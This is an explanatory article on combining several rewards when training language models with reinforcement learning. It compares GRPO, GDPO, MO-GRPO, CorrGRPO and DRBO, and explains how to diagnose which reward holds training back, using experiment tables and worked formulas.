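The clearest comparison is on tool calling, where a model must choose a software function and fill in its parameters. Liu and colleagues used a correctness reward from −3 to 3, a range six times as wide as that of their format reward, which was 0 or 1. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each method, for 100 steps with four responses per prompt, and tested it on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

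| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO scored higher on both accuracy and format, although the number of steps it needed to learn the format varied more from run to run. The gains were smaller on the 3B version of the model, where accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9% and the format score rose from 81.6% to 82.2%.

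The 0% is striking because this version did about as well as GDPO on the training reward for correctness. A likely explanation is that, without division by the standard deviation, large differences in correctness in some groups outweigh small differences in format in others. When all responses in a group have the same correctness score, only the format reward varies, and the division would enlarge its small differences to the same scale as in other groups.

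On maths, both rewards were 0 or 1, so any advantage for GDPO had to come from differences in spread and from the lost distinctions, not from mismatched ranges. The length reward was ungated. Accuracy after training was:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: GRPO / GDPO | DeepSeek-R1-7B: GRPO / GDPO | Qwen3-4B-Instruct: GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.6% / 86.2% | 94.1% / 93.9% | 93.9% / 93.9% |
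| AIME | 23.1% / 29.4% | 50.2% / 53.1% | 54.6% / 56.9% |
| AMC | 64.5% / 69.0% | 83.8% / 84.0% | 85.2% / 84.3% |
| Minerva | 43.5% / 44.0% | 53.2% / 53.8% | 52.4% / 51.9% |
| Olympiad | 44.3% / 46.6% | 60.2% / 59.7% | 66.8% / 67.5% |

GDPO beat GRPO in all five comparisons on the smallest model. On the two larger models, it won five of ten, tied one and lost four, and its average lead was under one point. But it kept responses within the length limit more often in all 15 comparisons. Part of its lead on the smallest model may be due to GRPO's correctness reward falling after about 400 of the 500 steps. Stopping training earlier might have narrowed the gap.

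The coding experiments trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a length reward given only when the code passed every test. When the only other reward was for the share of tests passed, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's across the four benchmarks, with about the same share of over-length responses. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors, GRPO matched or slightly beat GDPO's pass rate on three of the four benchmarks, but GDPO's share of over-length responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its bug rate 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

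A later comparison by another group was less favourable to GDPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven coding rewards. GDPO's average pass rate was within 0.2 points of GRPO's on the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher on the largest. They were testing their own rival method, but that gave them no obvious reason to favour GRPO over GDPO.

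### When a nearly mastered reward pushes hard

Normalising each reward separately has a cost, which appears when a model has almost mastered one of them. For a reward of 0 or 1, the GRPO formula simplifies. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give it as

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{failures}}{\text{passes}}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\text{passes}}{\text{failures}}}$$

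If 8 of 16 responses pass a check, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If 15 of 16 pass, each pass gets about +0.26 and the one failure gets about −3.87.

Suppose the 16 responses are answers to a maths problem. Half are correct, and all but one follow the required format. The one with the formatting error is correct. Before its batch step, GDPO gives that response +1 for correctness and −3.87 for format, which add up to −2.87. A wrong answer in the right format gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74. The model therefore learns to avoid the correct answer with a formatting error almost four times as strongly as a wrong answer in the right format. GRPO on the summed reward would give both responses −0.88.

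The format reward's standard deviation in this group is 0.24, against 0.5 for correctness, so it would supply about 19% of the variance in a plain sum, ignoring the slight correlation between the two rewards. Separate normalisation raises its share to 50%. Even if 98% of all responses have the right format, about 28% of groups of 16 will contain at least one failure, and in each of those groups the format reward regains its full influence.

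The developer may want this if the check concerns safety and a single failure is serious. For a check on minor layout, it mostly distracts from the harder objective. This is why SAW and SA-MRPO, two methods that change the weights during training, give less weight to rewards the model has already mastered.

Rare successes get the same boost. One pass among 15 failures gets an advantage of +3.87, and Wang, Basu and colleagues warn that the pass may be luck, since guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question would produce about four passes in 16. Their remedy gives every pass a fixed advantage and scales the failures to balance the passes. That would make the formatting problem worse, because a lone failure among 15 passes would then count 15 times as much as a pass.

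### MO-GRPO, CorrGRPO and overlapping rewards

MO-GRPO, which came out a few months before GDPO, also normalises each reward within the group and adds the results, but it has no batch step. Ichihara and colleagues prove that if $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, whatever its original scale. For two rewards that is 0.71 each, instead of 0.95 and 0.32. In the example where the rewards conflict, with a correlation of −0.5, both figures become 0.5, so the wide reward no longer has more influence than the narrow one. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the advantage.

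In the translation experiments, Llama with MO-GRPO kept writing Japanese. Its BLEURT score rose from 0.65 to 0.66 and its readability from 0.67 to 0.69. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred its translations to the starting model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO. MO-GRPO had the highest win rate in all five combinations of model and language pair, which included translation into Chinese. The Japanese result for Qwen2.5-3B with MO-GRPO is hard to interpret, because the two rewards barely measured what the judge preferred. The model won 88.8% of its comparisons although its BLEURT score hadn't changed and its readability had risen by only 0.01.

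Ichihara and colleagues also ran a toy test in which the policy chose among 50 options, with three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO found good options faster than GRPO. The test suits the method well because the same options were best under all three rewards, and the spread of the most variable reward was almost entirely noise. Shrinking that spread removed noise, but enlarging the spread of a reward the policy has nearly mastered can add it.

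Equal scales don't guarantee equal influence when rewards overlap. Suppose two of three rewards are effectively copies of each other and the third is independent. After normalisation, the two copies together supply 80% of the variance in the summed reward, and the independent reward supplies 20%. Coding rewards often overlap this way, because a program can't pass its tests unless it compiles and runs.

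CorrGRPO is a different response to correlated rewards. It keeps the summed reward, with its mean subtracted, and changes only the divisor:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l}\sum_{m}\rho_{lm}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward of response $i$, and $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$ within the group. Each reward's correlation with itself counts as 1, or as 0 if the reward doesn't vary. The divisor is √3 ≈ 1.73 for three uncorrelated rewards and √9 = 3 for three perfectly correlated ones. Updates are therefore smaller for groups whose rewards largely agree and larger for groups whose rewards conflict.

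The ordinary standard deviation that GRPO divides by also depends on the correlations between rewards, but high-variance rewards outweigh this effect. Hu and colleagues give an example with two low-variance rewards that are almost perfectly correlated and a high-variance reward that is nearly independent of them. The high-variance reward alone accounts for 91% of the variance in GRPO's divisor, whereas each reward counts equally in CorrGRPO's.

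Hu and colleagues show in an appendix that CorrGRPO only multiplies every GRPO advantage in a group by the same positive number, so in their example the wide reward still determines most of the differences between responses. CorrGRPO also doesn't recover the distinction that GDPO restores between totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2), which both become (−0.5, +0.5). Any benefit must come from the size of the updates and which groups count most in a batch.

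Even so, the reported gains are sizeable. In the coding experiments, the only ones that compared CorrGRPO with GDPO, its average pass rate was 0.8 to 4.2 points above GRPO's and higher than GDPO's at every model size. The largest model trained with CorrGRPO passed 24.1% of LeetCode problems, against 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO, although fewer of its programs ran without errors. For tool calling, the share of completely correct calls rose by 1.4 to 4.2 points on the main test. That test had only 80 examples, so the largest gain was about three examples. Hu and colleagues also trained agents to finish tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On the test that matched the training environment, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for a 3B model but fell from 80.3% to 79.6% for an 8B model.

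Another method, RDPO, deals with overlap between the rewards. According to Hu and colleagues, it "whitens" the rewards before adding them, which turns them into uncorrelated scores on a common scale.

### Choosing a method in practice

A sensible first step is to measure each reward's standard deviation within groups and multiply it by the reward's weight. If the products are similar, changing the scaling will probably make little difference. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents that TRL, an open-source training library, logs a mean and a standard deviation for every reward function. A standard deviation for the whole batch is only a rough guide, because it can include differences between prompts, which GRPO subtracts.

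If the rewards' spreads differ only because the rewards use different units, the simplest remedy is to divide each reward by a fixed constant, such as its typical spread early in training. This corrects the units without amplifying a rare failure later in training. GDPO is more convenient when spreads vary a lot between prompts or when nobody knows the scale of a learned reward in advance. It is least attractive when a minor reward is already close to its maximum. Rewards that overlap should each get a smaller weight or be merged into one.

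By default, TRL still adds the rewards and then normalises the sum (`sum_then_normalize`). Changing `multi_objective_aggregation` to `normalize_then_sum` switches to GDPO, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, and `reward_weights` sets the weights. Liu and colleagues also provide code for the verl and NeMo-RL libraries.

Several libraries have options that look similar but solve a different problem. In TRL, `scale_rewards=False` turns off division by the standard deviation, as does an optional setting in rLLM, another training library. Hugging Face cautions that the size of the updates then depends directly on the raw scale of the rewards. TRL's `scale_rewards="batch"` divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps groups with totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) distinct and avoids inflating small differences within a group, but a reward that supplied 90% of the variance in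 a group's totals still supplies 90% after scaling.

Rescaling rewards does not make a hard one easier to earn. In the maths runs, the easy length reward rose first under both GDPO and GRPO. When one reward is easier to earn than another, gating is a more direct remedy.

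## Finding the reward that holds the model back

Gating, rescaling and reweighting only help if the developer applies them to the right reward, and a low score alone doesn't show which one that is. Correctness may be low because the brevity reward is outweighing it, the problems are hard, the scores are mostly noise, or the model can't solve the problems at all. To help separate these causes, the developer can log each reward, train on each reward alone, and measure the covariance between each reward and the combined score.

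### Logging each reward separately

A high combined score can hide a low score on one reward. *Focal Reward* (2026), a method for training on rubrics with many criteria, is based on the observation that models can earn fairly high overall rewards and still have severe deficiencies on some criteria.

For each reward, the log should include the peak value, the step at which it occurred, and a final value averaged over the last few evaluations. Comparing only the start and the finish can hide a late decline. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on three rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.02 to 0.50, then fell to 0.36.

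Peak scores slightly overstate a model's performance, because the highest of many noisy evaluations is partly luck. Lu and Jiang's test split for MATH-500 has only 100 problems, and they evaluated the model about 60 times per run, so even a stable run would show some drop from its peak.

Comparing the peaks of different rewards is also risky. *REMOR* (2025), which trained a model to write peer reviews of scientific papers, classed metrics that peaked at about 0.1 as hard to improve and those that peaked at 0.4 to 0.6 as moderately hard. But one of its metrics, METEOR, measures the overlap between the review and the paper, and a perfect score would require an excessively long review, so a low peak on a metric like this isn't a fault in the model.

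A reward's definition can also make its log misleading. Lu and Jiang's conciseness reward is 1 if a response is shorter than the average of all training responses so far. Before training there is no average, so every response scores 1, and the score can then fall even as responses get shorter. The developer should log the length in tokens as well.

### Training on one reward at a time

A control run trains the same model on a single reward, with everything else unchanged. If the reward does much better alone than in the combined run, the other rewards are probably holding it back. The developer should keep logging all the rewards during the control run, including those that have no weight. Lu and Jiang's controls on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base show why:

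| Rewards used in training | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Final conciseness | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| All three | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 113 |

The combined run finished with lower accuracy than the accuracy-only run. About half of the gap is due to its lower peak, and the rest to its larger fall afterwards. Stopping the combined run at its peak would therefore have recovered only part of the loss.

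Training for accuracy also raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89 without any reward for clarity, so the clarity reward added little to what accuracy training already did. The conciseness reward is therefore more likely to be the one holding the model back. When trained on conciseness alone, the model ended up writing two-token responses.

In the clarity run, accuracy climbed to 0.48 before it collapsed, although nothing rewarded correct answers. This is probably because the clarity rule requires a LaTeX box with something in it, and the accuracy rule checks only answers inside such a box. Much of the early rise in accuracy in any of these runs may therefore come from the model learning where to put the answer.

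Lu and colleagues ran the same three controls on the larger Qwen3-8B. The accuracy-only and clarity-only models stayed close in their output probabilities, while the conciseness-only model moved steadily away from both. Conciseness peaked around step 165, but clarity didn't peak until after step 240, so if a control run stops too early, a reward that improves slowly can seem not to improve at all.

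A control run does not always give the highest score a reward can reach. In the table, clarity ended slightly higher with all three rewards (0.99) than alone (0.95). *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found a similar effect in an image generator. Training on faithfulness to the prompt alone made visual preference worse, and vice versa. Training on both with GDPO improved both, and it raised faithfulness more than training on faithfulness alone did.

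Poor results on the other metrics are normal in a control run. Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2020), in *DORB*, noted that optimising one metric for text generation mostly improves that metric alone, and Chen and colleagues saw retrieval get worse when they trained a shopping assistant only to recognise named entities. Such a decline shows that a reward can do damage when used alone, but it is weaker evidence that the reward is holding the model back than a decline in the combined run.

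### The covariance law

Each reward needs its own control run, which takes a lot of compute. Calculating the covariance between a reward and the combined score takes much less, because training already produces both scores. The covariance is positive when responses with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on that reward, and negative when they tend to score lower. Lu and Jiang prove that its sign gives the direction in which a small, idealised update moves the reward.

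For a single prompt, let $p(y)$ be the current probability of response $y$, $s(y)$ its combined score, and $r(y)$ its score on one reward, such as accuracy. The proof has three steps.

1. The update raises the average combined score but pays a KL charge for moving away from the current policy. The best compromise multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta s(y)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

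$$p^{+}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{\eta s(y')}}$$

2. When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s(y)}$ is close to $1 + \eta s(y)$. With $\bar s$ for the average combined score, the new probability becomes

$$p^{+}(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\big]$$

Responses with above-average scores become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

3. To find the change in the average of $r$, multiply each change in probability by $r(y)$ and add:

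$$\Delta \bar r \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\, r(y)\,\big(s(y) - \bar s\big) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)$$

Averaging over the prompts gives the law for the whole training set. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into a part from the reward itself and a part from its rivals:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, s) = w_k \mathrm{Var}(r_k) + \sum_{j \ne k} w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_k, r_j)$$

The reward's own contribution to the total is never negative, but the total can still be negative if responses that score well on this reward tend to score badly on another reward with a large weight.

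Suppose the maths assistant has two equally likely responses to a problem, a correct long one and a wrong short one. With weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity, the correct response scores 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. Accuracy has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.25 with brevity, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_{\text{accuracy}}, s) = 0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.6 \times (-0.25) = -0.05$$

Training therefore lowers accuracy. With a step size of 1, the law predicts a fall from 0.50 to 0.45, and the exact formula in step 1 gives 0.4502. After ten such steps, accuracy has fallen to 0.12, while the average combined score has risen from 0.50 to 0.58. Swapping the two weights would change the covariance to +0.05, and accuracy would rise.

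The covariance also moves toward zero as the correct response becomes rarer and contributes less to it. After those ten steps, it is only −0.02. A value near zero late in training can therefore mean that a reward has already collapsed, so the developer should track the covariance from the start.

In GRPO, the equivalent measurement is the covariance between each reward and the advantage, computed within each group and averaged over the batch. Dividing by a group's standard deviation changes how much the group counts in the average, but not the sign of its covariance. Estimates from single batches are noisy, so a moving average works better. Lu and Jiang use one in COVER, a controller that raises a reward's weight when its covariance falls below a target. GRPO's clipping rule removes part of the update, but they prove that the predicted improvement remains if that part is small enough.

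### How widespread interference is

To find out how often rewards interfere, Lu and Jiang tested nine existing algorithms along with COVER. Five of the nine combine rewards and the other four combine gradients. They used six datasets and nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but did not test every combination of them.

They count a run as showing interference if one objective falls from its peak by more than the usual step-to-step noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another objective improves after that peak. They chose the 15% threshold after looking at the results, in which accuracy-only runs lost at most 11% of their range and the combined runs they compared them with lost 23% to 45%, so a slightly different threshold would hardly matter for those runs.

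Lu and Jiang used this definition to count the 19 cases of interference described earlier, among 30 small-model runs on MATH-500. Accuracy was the objective that got worse in every case. One of the 19 barely counts as interference, since accuracy fell by only 0.04 and the model hardly changed. The main experiments used REINFORCE++, a related algorithm, without clipping. When Lu and Jiang repeated the runs with GRPO, they found interference in 21 of 30, all but one of them on Qwen2.5 models.

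Some larger models also lost accuracy under a plain weighted sum. Qwen2.5-7B-Base reached an accuracy of 0.66 but fell to 0.31 by step 210, although the result varied greatly between random seeds. Ministral-8B fell from 0.74 before training to 0.51, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.50 to 0.38. Qwen3-8B-Base, however, improved on all three objectives.

The most extreme case was XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. Lu and Jiang rewarded coverage (how much of the reference summary's wording appears in the model's summary), faithfulness (how much of the model's wording appears in the reference) and conciseness. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. Coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794 because the few words left were ones likely to be in the reference. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, programs shrank from 73 tokens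 to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424.

The results all involve shrinking responses, and all six datasets included the same conciseness reward. That reward compares each response with a running average, so the standard gets stricter as the model's responses get shorter. The study is therefore strong evidence about how pressure for brevity affects other objectives, but weaker evidence about sets of rewards that don't include brevity or that use a fixed length limit.

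### Where the law fails to predict a drop

If the covariance were a reliable warning that an objective is getting worse, the objectives that got worse would have a negative covariance on many prompts. For runs with equally weighted sums, the table compares how each objective changed with how often its covariance was negative.

| Dataset | Objective | Change from start to finish | Prompts with negative covariance |
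|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | Helpfulness | −0.04 | 42% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Accuracy | +0.77 | 0% |
| MATH-500 | Accuracy | +0.34, but −0.14 from its peak | 0% |
| MBPP | Tests passed | −0.14 | 0% |
| XSum | Coverage | −0.19 | 2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | Helpfulness | +0.33 | 29% |

The law fits the first two rows. On IFEval, the helpfulness reward was just a word count capped at 150 words, so it conflicted directly with conciseness. But the covariance gave almost no indication of the three largest declines. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the law describing a single update rather than a whole run.

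That can't be the full explanation, because many small steps in the right direction should still add up to an improvement. Some assumption behind the law must also fail in practice. The proof assumes that the update can adjust the probability of every response independently, but a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts. If it learns to write less on one problem, it may write less on others too.

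Hard problems make this worse. When every response in a group is wrong, accuracy does not vary, so its covariance is zero and the group never counts as negative. The update can still favour the shorter responses, as in the earlier example of four wrong answers. If the model then starts giving shorter responses to problems that need long working, accuracy falls there without any negative covariance in the log. This would fit the MATH-500 runs, but Lu and Jiang's measurements don't isolate this effect.

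The last row is a false alarm, because helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, again measured by a capped word count, rose from 0.39 to 0.72 despite a slightly negative average covariance. Averaging over the whole run may explain this. On GSM8K, the covariance for accuracy averaged 0.057 in the first 35 steps, while accuracy was climbing, and 0.009 after accuracy levelled off. The average over a long run can hide a short early climb, so a plot of the covariance over time is more informative than one number.

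A common alternative is to compute a separate gradient for each reward and check whether the gradients point in opposite directions. This test would have done no better. Lu and Jiang measured the gradients on three models and found them mostly aligned or unrelated, even though two of the models showed interference under nearly every method.

### Why some models are affected and others are not

The covariance law also doesn't explain why the same rewards and training procedure hurt Qwen2.5 and not Qwen3. Lu and Jiang's proposed explanation uses the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which rules out flat places far below the best result. If $V$ is the average combined score, $V^*$ its highest possible value and $\nabla V$ its gradient, the condition is

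$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \nabla V \rVert^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

for some positive number $\mu$. A climber on such a hill always has a slope to follow until the summit. When $\mu$ is large, the slope is steep wherever there is much left to gain. When $\mu$ is close to zero, the ground can be almost flat halfway up, and training can stall there with the easy objectives satisfied and the hard one still poor.

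Lu and Jiang derive a model-dependent formula for $\mu$. $\mu$ is larger when the model already gives the best response a high probability, when that response has a high combined score, and when the changes from different tokens reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. The formula expresses the probability as odds, which are 1 for a model that produces the best response half the time and about 0.01 for one that produces it 1% of the time. On this account, good all-round answers are easier to reach from Qwen3's starting point.

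The explanation is plausible but untested. Some of the terms in $\mu$ require too much computation for a modern language model, so Lu and Jiang could not check whether $\mu$ is larger for Qwen3. They also tried a training method based on the idea, but it did not bring the gains they wanted. The condition concerns only the combined score, which can reach its maximum while one objective gets worse. A flat region also more easily explains why accuracy might stop improving than why it would fall from a peak.

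Lu and colleagues also saw Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B lose accuracy as their answers got shorter. They suggest that these models either had little left to gain after pretraining or lacked the capacity to learn every objective. Model size alone can't be the reason, since the 1.7B Qwen3 model improved on all three objectives under most methods and the 7B Qwen2.5 model did not. Developers therefore need to recheck reward weights that worked on one model before using them on another.

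### Telling the causes apart

A reward that stays at its minimum is the easiest problem to recognise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The model failed every attempt, so all the attempts in each group got the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from. Raising the weight can't help, because any weight times zero is zero.

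*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's ability if the model would solve it at least once in unlimited attempts. In practice, a developer can run only a few hundred. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group 92% of the time, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses such repeated sampling to find the prompts that ordinary training can't learn from. Even 256 failures don't prove that the model can't solve a problem, because its success rate could still be as high as about 1%.

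A model may later learn a task that is currently beyond its ability. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph-search task that their model at first never solved. Methods that reward partial progress, encourage varied answers or assign credit more precisely all failed. The model eventually solved the task when they added easier examples to the training data, without changing the algorithm.

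A slow reward is harder to tell from a noisy one, because both have nearly flat, bumpy curves. *PAC* (2026), which chooses the task a model should practise next, ran into this problem and worked better when it used both recent progress and the size of the advantages. With progress alone, it lost accuracy on two benchmarks where gains were slow and the estimates of progress were noisier. With the size of the advantages alone, it neglected maths and kept choosing a logic-puzzle task that was already close to saturation.

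If a language model does the grading, the developer can also have it score the same responses twice. When noise makes up half the variance in the scores, the two sets will correlate at about 0.5. Repeating the training run with another random seed shows whether a dip in the curve was due to chance.

The causes can also occur together, or one can turn into another. A reward that is hard to earn may become unreachable during a combined run if pressure for brevity removes the long answers that used to earn it. The control run matters most in this case because it shows whether the model could have kept earning the reward without that pressure.

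| Cause | Combined run | Run on that reward alone | Covariance with the combined score | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard reward | Rises slowly and is still rising late | Also rises slowly | Small but mostly positive | Train for longer or add data |
| Conflicting reward | Stalls or falls while another reward improves | Ends clearly higher | Often negative, but can stay positive | Gate the rival reward or change the weights |
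| Noisy reward | Moves up and down without a trend | Does the same | Changes sign from batch to batch | Average several scores per response or improve the grader |
| Beyond the model's ability | Stays at its minimum, with every group tied | Does the same | Exactly zero | Add easier problems or start from a stronger model |

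## Raising the weight of the weakest metric with DRBO

When one reward is holding another back, a developer can have the weights change during training. Early versions used a *bandit*, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns which ones work best. Pasunuru and colleagues used a bandit to choose which reward to train on next. In *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, Min, Perez-Rosas and colleagues used bandits to adjust the weights on fluency, coherence and reflection quality for a model that writes counsellors' responses. Dynamic Reward Balancing Optimization (DRBO), by Chen and colleagues, takes a formula from bandit algorithms but uses it to shift weight towards metrics that are doing badly.

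### The training cycle

DRBO repeats three steps.

1. Put each metric on a common scale. For metric $j$, with $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ for the mean and standard deviation of 200 sampled rewards,

$$\tilde r_j = \frac{r_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

2. Train the model on the weighted sum of these standardised rewards.
3. Every few steps, recompute the weights from the rewards so far. Chen and colleagues did this every four or six steps in their first experiment and every 128 steps in their second.

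For the training itself they chose ReMax, an algorithm that Li, Xu and colleagues introduced in *ReMax* (2023). For each prompt, the model writes one response by sampling and another by always picking the most probable next token, known as the greedy response. The advantage is the difference between their rewards:

$$A = r(x, y_{\text{sampled}}) - r(x, y_{\text{greedy}})$$

If the sampled response scores 0.8 and the greedy one 0.5, the advantage is +0.3, so training makes the sampled response more likely. Like GRPO, ReMax doesn't need a second network to predict scores. Li and colleagues measured it to be about 1.6 times as fast as PPO, an older algorithm that does train such a network.

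Unlike GRPO, ReMax doesn't divide by the spread of a group's scores, so weights have a more direct effect. In the earlier example of four wrong answers, cutting the weight on brevity from 0.25 to 0.05 changed nothing under GRPO. Under ReMax, the same cut would make the advantage of a short response over a long greedy one five times smaller. The difference is greatest when each prompt has only one reward, as in Chen and colleagues' shopping experiment, because GRPO would then cancel the weight completely.

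### The inverse rule and the delta rule

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to set the weights. Both include a preset importance $W_j$ for each metric, normally 1, and an exploration bonus, which the formulas below leave out.

The *inverse* rule gives more weight to metrics with low scores. With $m_j$ for the average of metric $j$'s standardised reward since training began,

$$w_j = \frac{W_j / (m_j + 1)}{\sum_i W_i / (m_i + 1)}$$

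Suppose three metrics have standardised means of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4.

| Metric | Standardised mean | Mean plus 1 | 1 ÷ (mean plus 1) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Third | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.53 |

The third metric gets over half the weight. Adding 1 keeps the divisor positive only while the mean stays above −1. When the mean is just above −1, the weight becomes very large, and when the mean is below −1, the weight turns negative.

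The *delta* rule gives more weight to metrics that are still rising. With $d_j$ for the latest change in the average $m_j$,

$$w_j = \frac{e^{W_j d_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{W_i d_i/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01. For gains of 0.03, 0.01 and 0, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The inverse rule compares each metric with its own mean, so the "weakest" metric is not necessarily the one with the lowest raw score. If the 200 samples come from the starting model, accuracy of 0.3 and clarity of 0.9 both begin with a standardised score of about 0 and get the same weight. The rule then favours whichever metric improves least relative to its spread. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight shopping metrics, they identified multiple-choice accuracy as a bottleneck, although the untrained model scored 56 on it, its second-highest score,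 and 3 on extracting phrases. A rule based on saturation, like the one in *Focal Reward*, would instead depend on how much room each metric has left to improve.

The delta rule weights metrics by how their averages are changing, regardless of how weak they are. Chen and colleagues want it to favour weak metrics that have the potential to improve, but it gives the same boost to an easy metric that is rising quickly. If brevity is rising and correctness is falling, the rule moves weight from correctness to brevity, which is the opposite of what the maths assistant needs. A larger preset importance $W$ makes this worse. A metric whose average falls by 0.01 gets 37% of the weight of an unchanged metric when $W = 1$, but only 5% when $W = 3$.

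Both rules also react slowly, since they average over the whole run. If a metric has averaged 0.5 for 100 steps and then drops to −0.5 for ten steps, its average falls only to 0.41. The gain in the delta rule is

$$d_j = \frac{\text{latest reward} - \text{previous average}}{t}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps. At step 100, a reward one standard deviation above its past average counts as a gain of 0.01. At step 1,000 it counts as 0.001, so the weights drift back towards equality even if one metric is still rising steadily.

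### The exploration bonus

DRBO borrows the Upper Confidence Bound formula from bandit algorithms. An algorithm that uses it adds a bonus to each option's average payoff, with a bigger bonus for options it has rarely tried, and then picks the option with the highest total. The bonus keeps a few unlucky results from ruling out an option.

DRBO draws one metric at random at each step, with the current weights as probabilities, and adds 1 to that metric's count $n_j$. The counts start at 1. It then adds

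$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_j}}$$

to $m_j + 1$ in the inverse rule, or to $d_j$ in the delta rule. But DRBO measures every metric at every step, whichever one it draws. A low count therefore doesn't mean that a metric's score is uncertain, which is the usual reason for the bonus.

In the inverse rule, the bonus has the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose two metrics both have a standardised mean of 0, and after 100 steps their counts are 81 and 21. Their bonuses are 0.34 and 0.66, which raises the divisors to 1.34 and 1.66 and gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The metric with the lower count gets less weight, although Chen and colleagues write that the bonus encourages exploration of metrics "that have been sampled less". In their appendix on this step, they defend giving more weight to low scores but do not mention the reversal.

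The damage is probably limited. The bonus mostly makes the weights more equal. In the example with three metrics, equal counts after 100 steps would change the weights from 0.21, 0.26 and 0.53 to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. The bonus also makes a negative divisor less likely.

In the delta rule, the bonus favours metrics with low counts, as intended, but it is much larger than the gains. At step 100, with the same gains of 0.03, 0.01 and 0 and counts of 40, 32 and 31, the bonuses are 0.480, 0.536 and 0.545. Adding them to the gains and dividing by the temperature of 0.01 gives weights of 0.01, 0.53 and 0.46. The fastest-rising metric drops from 84% of the weight to 1% because DRBO happened to draw it a few more times.

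If training followed this formula, the delta weights would tend to swing from one metric to another as the counts changed. But Chen and colleagues report that the weights settled under both rules, so their code may apply the bonus differently from the published formula.

### Answers with citations

The first experiment used ALCE, a benchmark on which a model answers questions from retrieved documents and cites them. Chen and colleagues used two of its question sets, ASQA and ELI5. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, while ELI5 has questions that typically start with "why", "how" or "what". The three rewards were for fluency, correctness and citation quality, and the overall score is their plain average.

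| Model and questions | Untrained | Equal weights | Inverse | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ASQA | 44.46 | 46.11 | 47.11 | 47.56 |
| Llama-2-7B, ELI5 | 28.07 | 32.58 | 31.65 | 32.62 |
| Llama-3-8B, ASQA | 43.62 | 48.71 | 49.15 | 47.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELI5 | 35.32 | 36.46 | 36.92 | 36.84 |

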